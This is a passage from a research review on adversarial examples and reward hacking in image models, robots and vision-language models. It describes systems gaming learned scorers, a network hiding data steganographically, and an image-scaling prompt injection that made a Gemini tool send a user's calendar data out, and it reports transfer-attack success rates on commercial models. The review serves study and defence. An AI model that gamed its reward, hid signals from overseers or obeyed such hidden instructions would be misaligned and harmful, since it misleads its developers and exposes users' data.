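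*FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) reports similar behaviour in a program that makes pictures from text. An image generator turned a list of numbers into a picture, CLIP scored how well the picture matched the text, and the program adjusted the numbers to raise the score. When the program started from a picture of a dog with the text "A photo of a cat", it raised the score, but the picture still showed a dog, with slightly different colours. A person could see the colour change but would have no reason to call the animal a cat.

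In a photo-editing example from *FASTER* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a program asked to add sunglasses raised the CLIP score from 0.223 to 0.356 without adding any. When the program also used guidance from an image generator, visible sunglasses appeared, but the score was only 0.271. The failed edit therefore scored higher than the successful one. This is a single illustration, so it doesn't show how often such edits fail.

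The clearest case of a nearly invisible signal is in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), by Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler. They trained one network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn maps into aerial photographs. Part of the training objective was for the second network to recover the original photograph from the first network's map. A map doesn't record roof colours or single trees, so a detailed recovery should be impossible, yet the second network restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof from a map that looked solid grey there. The first network had learned to store the missing details as faint variations in the map. Adding noise of about three levels out of 256 to the map disrupted the recovered photograph almost as much as stronger noise did, and compressing the map as a JPEG destroyed the recovery.

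Chu and colleagues compare this training to a continual adversarial attack by the first network on the second. Nobody had asked for a hidden signal, but hiding one lowered the loss. But the second network was also learning, and it became easier to manipulate as training went on, which doesn't happen with a finished classifier. The case shows that ordinary training can discover nearly invisible signals, but it is weaker evidence that training would do so against a fixed classifier.

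### Failures that anyone can see

Developers often tune image generators to raise a preference score from a network trained to predict which pictures people will like. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises but the pictures don't improve. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) treats this as a form of adversarial attack. In one of the paper's tests, tuning the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised the target score, HPSv2.1, from 23.57 to 24.93, while PickScore, another preference score, fell from 20.55 to 20.21.

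They tested the comparison with attacks by measuring how sharply the target score r reacts to small changes in a picture x:

r(x) − the lowest r(x + δ) over all perturbations δ up to a set length

High sharpness means that the scorer is oversensitive. During tuning, higher sharpness went with lower scores from PickScore and a third scorer, ImageReward (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67). These correlations suggest a link between oversensitivity and worse images, but sharpness and quality could both have drifted as training went on, and the other scorers are imperfect measures of human judgement.

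Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found visible defects in the generated pictures with every scorer they tried. The defects included misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. They then gave the scorers 202 pairs of pictures, each pair with one clean and one defective. The preference scorer HPS favoured the clean picture in 108 pairs, hardly better than guessing. A scorer based on an object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. This looks more like excessive invariance than oversensitivity, because the pictures became worse and the score did not fall.

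The same process can exploit predictors that don't work on images. In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021), Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues trained networks to predict how well a design would perform, then adjusted designs by gradient ascent to raise the prediction. For a simulated robot body with 60 adjustable parameters, the best of 128 resulting designs had a true score of 0.293, while the best design in the training data scored 0.565. But for superconducting materials, gradient ascent improved on the best known design, from 0.399 to 0.518. Imperceptibility has little meaning for a list of design parameters, so these results are relevant only to the mechanism.

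Robots can also exploit a learned visual reward model. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a piece of furniture. Its rewards came from Robometer, a network that estimates success from camera images.

 

Robometer training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but it also raised the share of attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points. In tests of the trained controllers on a physical robot, Robometer training raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%.

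Robometer separated successes from failures well overall, because most failures achieved little and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored almost as high as success, so training replaced low-scoring failures with a mix of successes and wrong-drawer openings. Anyone watching would notice that the robot had opened the wrong drawer. The robot also couldn't adjust single pixels in its camera image, so it could hardly have produced a perturbation like the one in the panda image.

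General-purpose models can be poor judges too. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), robots that learned from the judgements of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly by finding behaviour that looked like progress but didn't complete the task.

### Goodhart's law

Gilmer and colleagues call adversarial robustness an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. One way to see the connection is to write a score as

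score = what it should measure + error

On ordinary photographs the error may be small, so the score ranks them well. An optimiser raises the total score, regardless of which part of it grows. In the goldfish example, a typical change of about one level per value raised the score by 5 through error alone. Drawing a real goldfish would take far larger changes, so the error is easier to increase.

Goodhart's law applies to more than neural networks, and Gilmer and colleagues note that hand-written classification programs and people can also be fooled. The law also covers errors of any size. The panda and the wrong drawer are both examples, but only the panda depends on a change that people can't see. General evidence for the law is therefore weak evidence that invisible changes matter.

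A score can mislead even when images aren't optimised for it directly. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) generated pictures by raising the class scores of an adversarially trained classifier. They evaluated the pictures with the Inception Score, which is higher when a separate classifier labels pictures confidently. On ImageNet, their pictures scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. But on a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, where lower is better, their pictures scored 36.0 and BigGAN's scored 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between models, so the second classifier also labels them confidently.

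### How well do the remedies work?

Adversarially trained scorers help most directly with oversensitivity. When Santurkar and colleagues changed a picture to raise their robust classifier's score for a class, recognisable features of that class appeared, even though the classifier was only 45% accurate. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), human raters clearly preferred pictures guided by a robust classifier to pictures guided by an ordinary one.

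It takes fewer resources to make an existing scorer less sensitive. Liu and colleagues averaged the CLIP score over randomly shifted, resized, recoloured and partly covered copies of each picture. A perturbation then had to work on most copies, and the program quickly turned the dog into a white cat. Kim and Sim gave each picture approximately the worst score among its near neighbours, and made a similar adjustment to the generator's parameters. In the test described above, PickScore rose to 21.53 instead of falling, and HPSv2.1 reached 32.02. A comparison by 17 people also favoured the method, though Kim and Sim consider that group too small to be conclusive.

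Restricting the pictures a program can produce is less dependable by itself. *IQPFR* (2025) restores damaged photographs of faces by building pictures from a fixed set of components learned from high-quality faces, which should leave fewer adversarial examples to find. But Liu and colleagues' program also had to use a generator trained on real photographs, and it still found a high-scoring picture of a dog.

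Using several scorers gives mixed results. Trabucco and colleagues scaled performance on seven design tasks to make the tasks comparable, then compared methods by their average.

| Method | Average performance |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on one predictor | 0.750 |
| Lowest prediction of several predictors | 0.829 |
| Average prediction of several predictors | 0.852 |
| Conservative predictor | 0.985 |

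The conservative predictor is trained in a way that resembles adversarial training. Training starts from known designs, follows the gradient for 50 steps to find designs with inflated predictions, and lowers those predictions. It also raises the predictions for real designs, so that the predictor doesn't underestimate every design.

Combining scorers helps less if they all miss the same flaws. Hong and colleagues combined HPS with the object detector, but the generator still produced oversaturated and deformed pictures. They then added a scorer built to detect defects, using about 200 example pictures. On a separate benchmark, the realism score rose from 0.48 to 0.58.

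Developers can also limit the optimisation itself. *GARDO* (2025) notes that a common safeguard prevents the worst reward hacking but often slows learning and hinders exploration. In a small test by Zhou and colleagues, a moderate weight on the target score improved pictures without lasting damage to other measures. The largest weight added little to the target score and worsened three others.

Limiting how far training could move the controller from its original version wouldn't have solved the drawer problem. Luo and colleagues found that the Robometer-trained controllers had moved about as far from the original as controllers trained on rewards without the side effect. They instead scored each attempt again on altered images in which every object the instruction didn't name was back in its original place. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward, and wrong-drawer failures rose by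 only 1.9 points while success rose by 14.1. Making Robometer resistant to small pixel changes would probably not have had this effect, because an open drawer is a large change to the image.

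## Would a real attacker need the change to be invisible?

Natural disturbances rarely line up with a harmful perturbation, but an attacker can compute one or reuse one computed for a similar model. That is a good reason to worry about attackers, but most of them can fool a classifier with a change that anyone could see, so it is a much weaker reason to worry about invisible changes. The exceptions are cases where someone else will look at the image and cares how it looks.

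### How much freedom does an attacker have?

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers from most to least restricted in what they can submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given image, changed in any way that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
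| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | Wearing a disguise to get past face recognition while guards watch |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Sending spam or malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Only the first row requires an invisible change. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone might attack under that restriction and were "unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability". In the other rows, the people who see the image either don't mind the change or can't tell there was one. Boxing fans who haven't paid will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. Guards who don't know a banned visitor's real face have nothing to compare the disguise with.

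The guards show why "invisible" is usually too strict a requirement. Outside a laboratory, few people have both the original and the altered image to compare, so the altered one only has to pass for an ordinary picture. The changes can therefore be large.

Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples* that a machine can't detect whether an input's perturbation is small or large, and conclude that both have the same impact on security. Borji adds that nobody checks the inputs to systems built to run at scale. If a service verifies millions of faces automatically, having a person check them would defeat its purpose, so an attacker can submit an obviously altered image.

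Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can be more valuable, because the attacker can deny it more easily or use it for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't find an invisible perturbation can use a visible one instead, so a defence that stops only invisible changes removes just one of many options.

Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this on the strongest digit classifier of the time, which Madry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Many researchers had failed to break it within that limit. When Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and altered only the background, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%, although every digit was still readable. They also drew a straight line across the digit at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the network. The median number of attempts before the classifier made an error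 was six.

It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Research on defences usually assumes that the defender commits to a classifier and the attacker then studies it. But the developers of a spam filter keep seeing new tricks and retraining it. If attackers have to settle on a method first, the defender can collect examples and learn to recognise them, so even a modest defence may be useful for a while. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that used nearly the same rules, with a random starting image and a limit on the norm of the change. They knew of no applied work that had used those rules to secure a real system.

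### Easier ways to cause the same error

The most common example in those papers is a stop sign that someone alters slightly so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either attack takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Carmakers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, since wind blows some over and some junctions lack signs they should have.

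An attacker may gain more from subtly altering a sign than from knocking it down. Passers-by may report a fallen sign, whereas a subtly altered one could stay up for months, and a car might handle a missing sign more safely than one it reads as a speed limit. But an attacker who wants a specific misreading can use a visible change, such as covering the sign with a picture of another sign or adding stickers that look like ordinary vandalism.

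Other popular examples have similar problems:

- **Licence plates.** A driver might want a plate that looks normal to the police but that a traffic camera misreads. A misreading can lead to a human review, where a person reads the plate correctly. A clear spray that overexposes the photograph defeats the reviewer as well.
- **Cheques.** A fraudster could alter a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount. The bank would reverse the payment sooner if the picture didn't match what the machine had read, so ordinary forgery may be the better choice.
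- **Face recognition at a guarded door.** Researchers have made patterned glasses that cause a system to mistake the wearer for someone else. An intruder would do better with a good prosthetic disguise, which also fools the guard.

In the last two cases, an invisible change can be worse for the attacker than a visible one, because anyone who checks the image will still see what it really shows.

A recent attack on depth perception is a good example of how little subtlety an attacker may need. Many robots and vehicles judge distance with two cameras side by side. The software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. With the shift measured in pixels,

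distance = (focal length × gap between the cameras) / shift

Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 0.3 metres apart. A shift of 20 pixels means the object is 15 metres away. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour. It would then measure a shift of 30 or 10 pixels instead of 20, and place the object at 10 or 30 metres.

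The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A self-driving car's perception system then judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The pattern was plainly visible, and it affected conventional algorithms as well as AI models. Rampazzi notes that a striped fence can have the same effect, so the error can happen without an attacker. Making a network ignore tiny pixel changes would not solve this problem, because the software fails on a large pattern that really is ambiguous.

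### Submitting ordinary images until one fails

Some attackers don't have to alter anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered images and waits for the classifier to get one wrong. If its error rate on such images is e, the attacker needs 1/e attempts on average, and the chance of at least one error in k attempts is

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

Defences can make this attack easier. The adversarial training that cut accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs from about 95% to 87% also cuts the average number of attempts needed to find an error from 20 to about 8, and raises the chance of finding one within ten attempts from 40% to 75%. Gilmer and colleagues found that many published defences raised the error rate on clean images. They argue that we should assume such a system has become less secure unless its designers can show that attackers are restricted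 to the changes it resists.

People fool "Not Hotdog", a phone app that detects hot dogs in pictures, for fun. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter in which users had done so with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The users presumably had no special expertise and no access to the app's neural network.

The attack works only if the attacker doesn't mind which image gets through. Someone who wants to post an intimate picture of a former partner needs the filter to miss that picture, and a social media site might ban the account after one failed attempt. A high average error rate is little help to this person, who would benefit more from a method that reliably makes the filter misclassify a chosen image.

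Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, uses a separate passage to disagree with his colleagues' argument that a classifier with more errors among the possible inputs should be easier to attack. He thinks the volume of errors is mostly irrelevant, and that security depends on whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them at will and use them against other models. For example, FGSM produces a single image for each photograph and each ε. That image is a single point with no volume, but most undefended networks are very likely to misclassify it.

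This is a strong objection to judging security by error rates on ordinary images. A misclassified photograph gives an attacker one working input, which the defender can add to a blocklist. With FGSM, the attacker can make adversarial examples from new photographs, and can often prepare them on a different model because they transfer. The argument from natural improbability also loses its force here, since an error that is extremely unlikely to occur naturally can still be the easiest one for an attacker to find.

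But none of Goodfellow's criteria involves visibility. A printed patch or a projected checkerboard can also be easy to make and repeat, and can work against several systems. His dissent is therefore a reason to worry about computed attacks in general. It would be a reason to worry especially about invisible ones only if they were easier to find than visible ones or worked against more systems, but a tighter limit on the change gives the attacker fewer perturbations to choose from.

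### When is a defence worth its cost?

Goodfellow advises estimating how often attacks will occur and choosing the classifier that makes the fewest errors at that rate. A realistic estimate usually falls between no attacks, which is too optimistic, and every input being an attack, which is too pessimistic. For example, according to a figure the paper takes from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), the defence proposed there makes sense only if at least 7.1% of inputs are attacks.

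The defence, adversarial logit pairing, is a form of adversarial training. It penalises the network when its class scores, or logits, for an image and its perturbed copy differ, so the network learns to give both similar scores and not just the same label.

If a share p of all inputs are attacks, a classifier's overall accuracy is

(1 − p) × accuracy on ordinary images + p × accuracy on attacked images

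On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues report that the defended network was right on 72% of ordinary images and 27.9% of attacked ones, while an undefended network was right on 0.7% of attacked ones. They don't give the undefended network's accuracy on ordinary images, but the figure of 7.1% implies that it was about 74.1%. The defence then costs 2.08 percentage points on ordinary images and gains 27.2 points on attacked ones. The two networks do equally well when

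(1 − p) × 2.08 = p × 27.2

which gives p = 2.08/(2.08 + 27.2), or 7.1%.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Errors per 1,000 images, undefended | Errors per 1,000 images, defended |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 259 | 280 |
| 1% | 267 | 284 |
| 7.1% | 311 | 311 |
| 20% | 406 | 368 |

This calculation treats every error as equally harmful. Attackers presumably choose errors that matter, so a fairer calculation would give those errors more weight. If one successful attack does as much harm as ten ordinary mistakes, the threshold falls to 0.8%. If it does as much harm as a hundred, the threshold is 0.08%, or about one input in 1,300. A bank might well accept the defence on those terms, but the developer of a photo album app probably wouldn't.

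The calculation also assumes that attackers use the attack the researchers tested, which changed pixel values by up to 16 levels and took ten steps. Attackers who know about the defence can take more steps. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a released version of the defended network with up to 1,000 steps, under the same limit on pixel values. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, about the same as the undefended network's accuracy under the ten-step attack. The defence then gains nothing on attacked images and still loses accuracy on ordinary ones, so it isn't worth using, whatever the share of attacks.

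Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result, but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published 27.9% came from other models, which they had not released. Mosbach and Andriushchenko (2018) later found that the method may provide some protection, though much less than its inventors had claimed. If the true gain were 5 points instead of 27.2, the threshold would rise from 7.1% to 29%. The 7.1% figure therefore illustrates how to weigh a defence, but it doesn't reliably show whether this one was worth having.

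### What do real attackers do?

Estimating p requires evidence about actual attacks. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) concluded that real attackers use simple tactics. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

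Apruzzese and colleagues then turned to a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing websites, the fake login pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Among a small subset of the others, Apruzzese's team found decades-old evasion techniques. Researchers later reused pages from the same detector, and these had blurry logos and patterned backgrounds that a visitor can see.

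The results of a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors were similar. The organisers ranked teams by how few queries they sent to the detector. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers who count only queries or computing power underestimate the human time an attack takes. Of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured the human effort.

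Real systems also make gradients harder to use. Facebook's spam detector has several layers, some of which don't use machine learning, and the early ones block anyone who sends queries in bulk. The detector's response is delayed and depends on all the layers, so a spammer learns little about why an attempt failed. An attacker has to get past the whole system, so fooling one neural network may not be enough.

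This evidence could miss invisible attacks, though. The 9,000 pages were those on which the detector was uncertain, whereas the panda attack made GoogLeNet almost certain of the wrong answer. A phishing page with that kind of perturbation could pass as harmless without reaching the experts. Incident databases could also miss a successful invisible attack, since it might look like an ordinary error or go unnoticed. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot prove a negative, and call for forensic methods that could recognise such attacks.

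Later work hasn't changed the picture much:

- *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, mostly from a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. In some of them, academics had attacked a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to.
- Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, studied messages that got past every security layer at five companies over ten months. Some of the linked pages used bot detection to keep automated scanners out, so that a classifier might never see the page it was supposed to judge.
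- *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of intruders using gradients. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Boulila and colleagues' messages came from recipients who had spotted and reported them, so the collection leaves out any that fooled everyone.

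Phishing is a useful test of whether visibility matters, because a phishing page has to get past a detector and then deceive a person. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed 470 people screenshots of websites and asked which were genuine. Half the participants saw ordinary phishing pages among the genuine ones. The other half saw phishing pages altered to evade a detector, some by the researchers and some by real phishers.

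Three of the researchers' four alterations fooled people about as often as ordinary phishing pages did. These were a row of extra images at the bottom, a password box that showed the typed characters, and a new background. People noticed the fourth, added spelling mistakes, significantly more often. A new background is a large change by any norm, but visitors had no reason to find it odd. The real phishers' evasive pages were easier to spot than ordinary phishing pages, so the phishers had apparently given up some credibility to get past the detector. Everyone in the study knew it was about phishing, so people would probably catch fewer of these pages in everyday life.

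### Photographs and artwork that fight back

People who want to protect their own pictures by misleading a machine have the clearest need for invisible changes, because the pictures must keep their value to human viewers. Someone who posts a portrait wants friends to see a normal face, and an illustrator can't sell work covered in visible noise.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) built *Fawkes* to protect people from companies that collect photographs online to train face recognition. Such a system uses a network Φ to convert a face x into a list of features. Fawkes picks a different person's face t and looks for the perturbation r that makes

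the distance between Φ(x + r) and Φ(t)

as small as possible, while a measure of visible difference stays below a limit. A company that trains on the cloaked portraits learns the wrong features for that person's name. When a security camera later takes an unaltered picture, the system should fail to match it. In the researchers' tests this worked against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Megvii.

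*Glaze* (2023), from the same group at the University of Chicago, applies the idea to artistic style. It alters a painting so that an image generator trained on it learns a different style. *Nightshade* (2023) is meant to damage the generator. A picture that looks like a dog to people might carry the features of a cat, so a model trained on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when a user asks for dogs. Shan and colleagues reported that fewer than 100 such pictures could corrupt Stable Diffusion XL's response to one prompt.

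All three tools alter training data, unlike the attacks on finished classifiers in the rest of this report, but they exploit the same sensitivity of a network's features to small changes. Even with these tools, the changes can be more or less visible. Glaze's changes show more on areas of flat colour, and artists can choose a stronger setting, so they have to decide how much visible damage to accept for the protection.

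The protection has not worked well against people who try to remove it. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that someone who posts a cloaked photograph can't change the copies others have downloaded, whereas the company that collected them can wait for a better network or train one on cloaked faces. The company needs to succeed only once to make all the old photographs usable.

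Artists have the same problem. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) got around Glaze and two similar tools with simple methods, such as adding noise to a picture and then running it through ready-made upscaling software. The makers of Glaze released a stronger version in response, but an update can't protect pictures already online. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) identified Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and then removed much of the perturbation.

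So the tools may still hinder a company that collects pictures carelessly and doesn't process them, but an artist shouldn't count on them against someone determined to copy a particular style. They are also the one case here in which making networks less oversensitive would hurt the people using the perturbations, because a network that ignored invisible changes would learn the artist's real style.

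### Medical images

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, describe the best motive for an invisible attack on an ordinary classifier. Suppose an insurer pays for an operation only if its software finds disease in the patient's scan. A dishonest clinic could add a perturbation that makes the software find it. The clinic has reason to keep the change invisible, because it must submit an image of that patient, and an auditor may later compare the image with the original or ask a doctor to look at it. Billing fraud is already common in the United States, so there are people with a motive.

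An invisible change has an advantage here, because a swapped or crudely edited scan could be evidence of fraud. If an auditor questions the claim, the clinic can blame a software error. But a doctor who reads the scan will still see a healthy patient, so a clinic that expects such a review would do better to deceive both the doctor and the software. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) showed that this was possible by using a neural network to insert visible, realistic tumours into lung scans. Radiologists who didn't know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours.

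An attacker would therefore need the change to be invisible only if software makes the decision, nobody examines the scan at the time, and someone might check it for tampering later. This arrangement is unusual, but plausible for cheap, routine claims. The insurer could protect itself by having doctors read a random sample of the scans or by taking the images directly from the scanner.

### Images that a person and an AI agent both see

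AI agents that browse websites and operate computers give attackers a newer reason to hide a change, because the user may be watching the screen. A user would notice an image containing the words "send me the user's passwords". But a seller could perturb a product photograph so that a shopping agent prefers it, while the customer sees an ordinary product. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested attacks of this kind on simulated websites in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*.

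This is a more convincing threat than the altered stop sign, because the attacker can give the model the exact pixels and the picture still has to serve its normal purpose. Again, the attacker doesn't need the change to be strictly invisible. The seller supplies the photograph, so the customer has no original to compare it with, and a slightly grainy picture would arouse little suspicion.

The attacker also has easier ways to hide an instruction. One is to put text on a web page in the same colour as the background. Another exploits the way many systems shrink large images before passing them to a model. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits made pictures containing a written instruction that became legible only after shrinking. It used one of them to get a Google Gemini tool to send a user's calendar data to an outside address.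 The user saw a harmless picture, but the model correctly read the hidden instruction, so the same attack could have worked on a model with no oversensitivity.

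## Can invisible changes defeat systems in use today?

Invisible changes can defeat open vision-language models almost completely if the attacker has a copy of the model and can submit an image file. Attackers can also mislead closed commercial models, but the changes may be faintly visible. When the image reaches the model through a moving camera, successful attacks have used patterns that anyone can see.

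### What does the attacker need to know?

Computing a model's gradient takes its parameters. Attackers who don't have the parameters must estimate the gradient or use one from another model.

| What the attacker has | How the attack works | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | Computes the perturbation from the model's own gradient | Many providers keep their models private |
| Only the model's answers | Submits many slightly different images and compares the answers | The provider can limit the number of queries |
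| A similar model | Computes the perturbation on that model and relies on transfer | The two models may respond differently |

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured how many queries an attack needs when the attacker sees only the classifier's outputs. The attacks had to make an ImageNet classifier return a preselected wrong class while changing each pixel value by no more than about 13 levels. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the classifier returned its confidences and about 2.7 million when it returned only a label. A provider can therefore greatly increase the number of queries these attacks need by withholding confidences.

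Some systems are partly public. A vision-language model uses an image encoder to convert the picture into features and a language model to write the answer, and developers often take the encoder from a public source. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four open models using only their encoders, which held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. With changes of up to about 13 levels, at least 93% of attacks on each model produced a description that no longer matched the original picture.

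Getting a particular wrong description was much harder. When Zini and colleagues tried to make a model describe an unrelated picture instead, they succeeded 41% of the time with Granite-Vision and 2% with Phi-3.5-Vision. Raising the limit to 51 levels didn't help with Phi. They used a small language model to judge whether descriptions matched, so the exact rates depend on how strict it was. But if an attacker only wants the answer to be wrong, keeping the language model secret gives little protection to a developer who uses a public encoder.

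### When does a perturbation transfer?

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues tested whether perturbations made to fool one network also fool others. They used three classifiers of handwritten digits, two trained on one half of the MNIST training set and one on the other half. Perturbations just large enough to fool one network raised the others' error rates from about 2% on clean digits to between 5% and 26%. Enlarging the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel raised the error rates to between 22% and 98%.

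A simple model shows why a perturbation made for one network may have to be larger to fool another. Suppose two networks have flat decision boundaries at the same distance d from an image, and the angle between the shortest directions to the two boundaries has cosine c. A perturbation aimed straight at the first boundary must have length d/c to cross the second. If c is 0.6, that is about 1.7 times the length needed to cross the first, which is about how much Szegedy and colleagues enlarged their perturbations. An attacker who doesn't know the target model can compensate with a larger change, but it will be easier to see.

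Among vision-language models, transfer depends mostly on the image encoder. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) paired the same language model with different encoders and tested each combination on questions about photographs. CLIP is the standard encoder. FARE is an adversarially trained version of CLIP whose features stay close to the original's. AdvXL-G is a separate encoder, adversarially trained on a very large collection of web images. The table shows accuracy under attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8 levels.

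| Perturbation computed against | Accuracy with CLIP | Accuracy with FARE | Accuracy with AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 66.7% | 68.0% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| FARE | 44.5% | 22.6% | 66.5% |
| AdvXL-G | 70.9% | 63.4% | 35.3% |

Perturbations computed against CLIP had almost no effect on the other two encoders, even though the language model was the same. Perturbations computed against FARE, which its developers built from CLIP, did considerable damage to CLIP. Using an encoder unlike any public one should therefore make an attack harder, but attackers can prepare for this by computing a perturbation against several encoders at once.

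### How often do attacks transfer to commercial models?

Jia, Qin and colleagues used five public encoders in this way in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026). They paired 1,000 photographs with unrelated target pictures and altered each photograph until its features resembled those of its target in all five encoders. During the search they also varied exposure and colour balance, so that the perturbation wouldn't depend on fine details of any one encoder. They asked each commercial model to describe the altered photograph and its target, and counted the attack as successful if GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions at 0.5 or more out of 1.

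The table gives the results from August 2026, next to the better of two earlier attacks on each model.

| Model | Better earlier attack | Attack by Jia's team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Newer releases have not been clearly harder to fool. The same attack succeeded less often on Claude Opus 5 (75.6%) than on Opus 4.8 (82.2%), but more often on Gemini 3.7 Flash (81.2%) than on 3.5 Flash (77.6%). Another attack, in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

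The threshold of 0.5 is generous, since it only requires the two descriptions to share a main subject. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports results for a threshold of 0.9, at which its best attack succeeded between 3.3% and 15.0% of the time, depending on the model. Letting a model reason before answering made no consistent difference. Both papers tested an earlier method, FOA-Attack, on GPT-5.4. It succeeded 29.6% of the time at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.6% at 0.9, though the two tests may have differed in other ways. These attacks can often make a commercial model report the wrong kind of object, which may be enough to get an image past a filter, but they rarely make the model describe the details of a chosen picture.

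The changes may also be visible. Jia and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16 levels, about sixteen times the change to the panda. Kurakin and colleagues describe changes of up to that size as small noise, "if perceived at all". The success rates don't show how often an attack limited to one or two levels would transfer.

Simple ways of cleaning up an image only partly reduced the attack's success. On a smaller sample of 100 pairs and six slightly older commercial models, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time without a defence. Saving the image as a JPEG reduced this to 80.3%, replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood to 60.5%, and using a neural network trained to remove perturbations to 58.7%. The undefended rate on the full 1,000 pairs was 75.0%. Jia and colleagues had also used samples of 100 pairs to choose the attack's settings, which may have inflated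 the success rates on the smaller sample.

### Do printed pictures and real objects work?

An attacker can set every pixel of a file they submit, but not of a picture that a robot or car takes itself. To test whether perturbations survive being photographed, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and altered photographs on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. They held the phone roughly straight above the page in ordinary indoor light, without precisely controlling the distance or angle. Software then found the corners of each page, straightened the picture and cut out the individual images.

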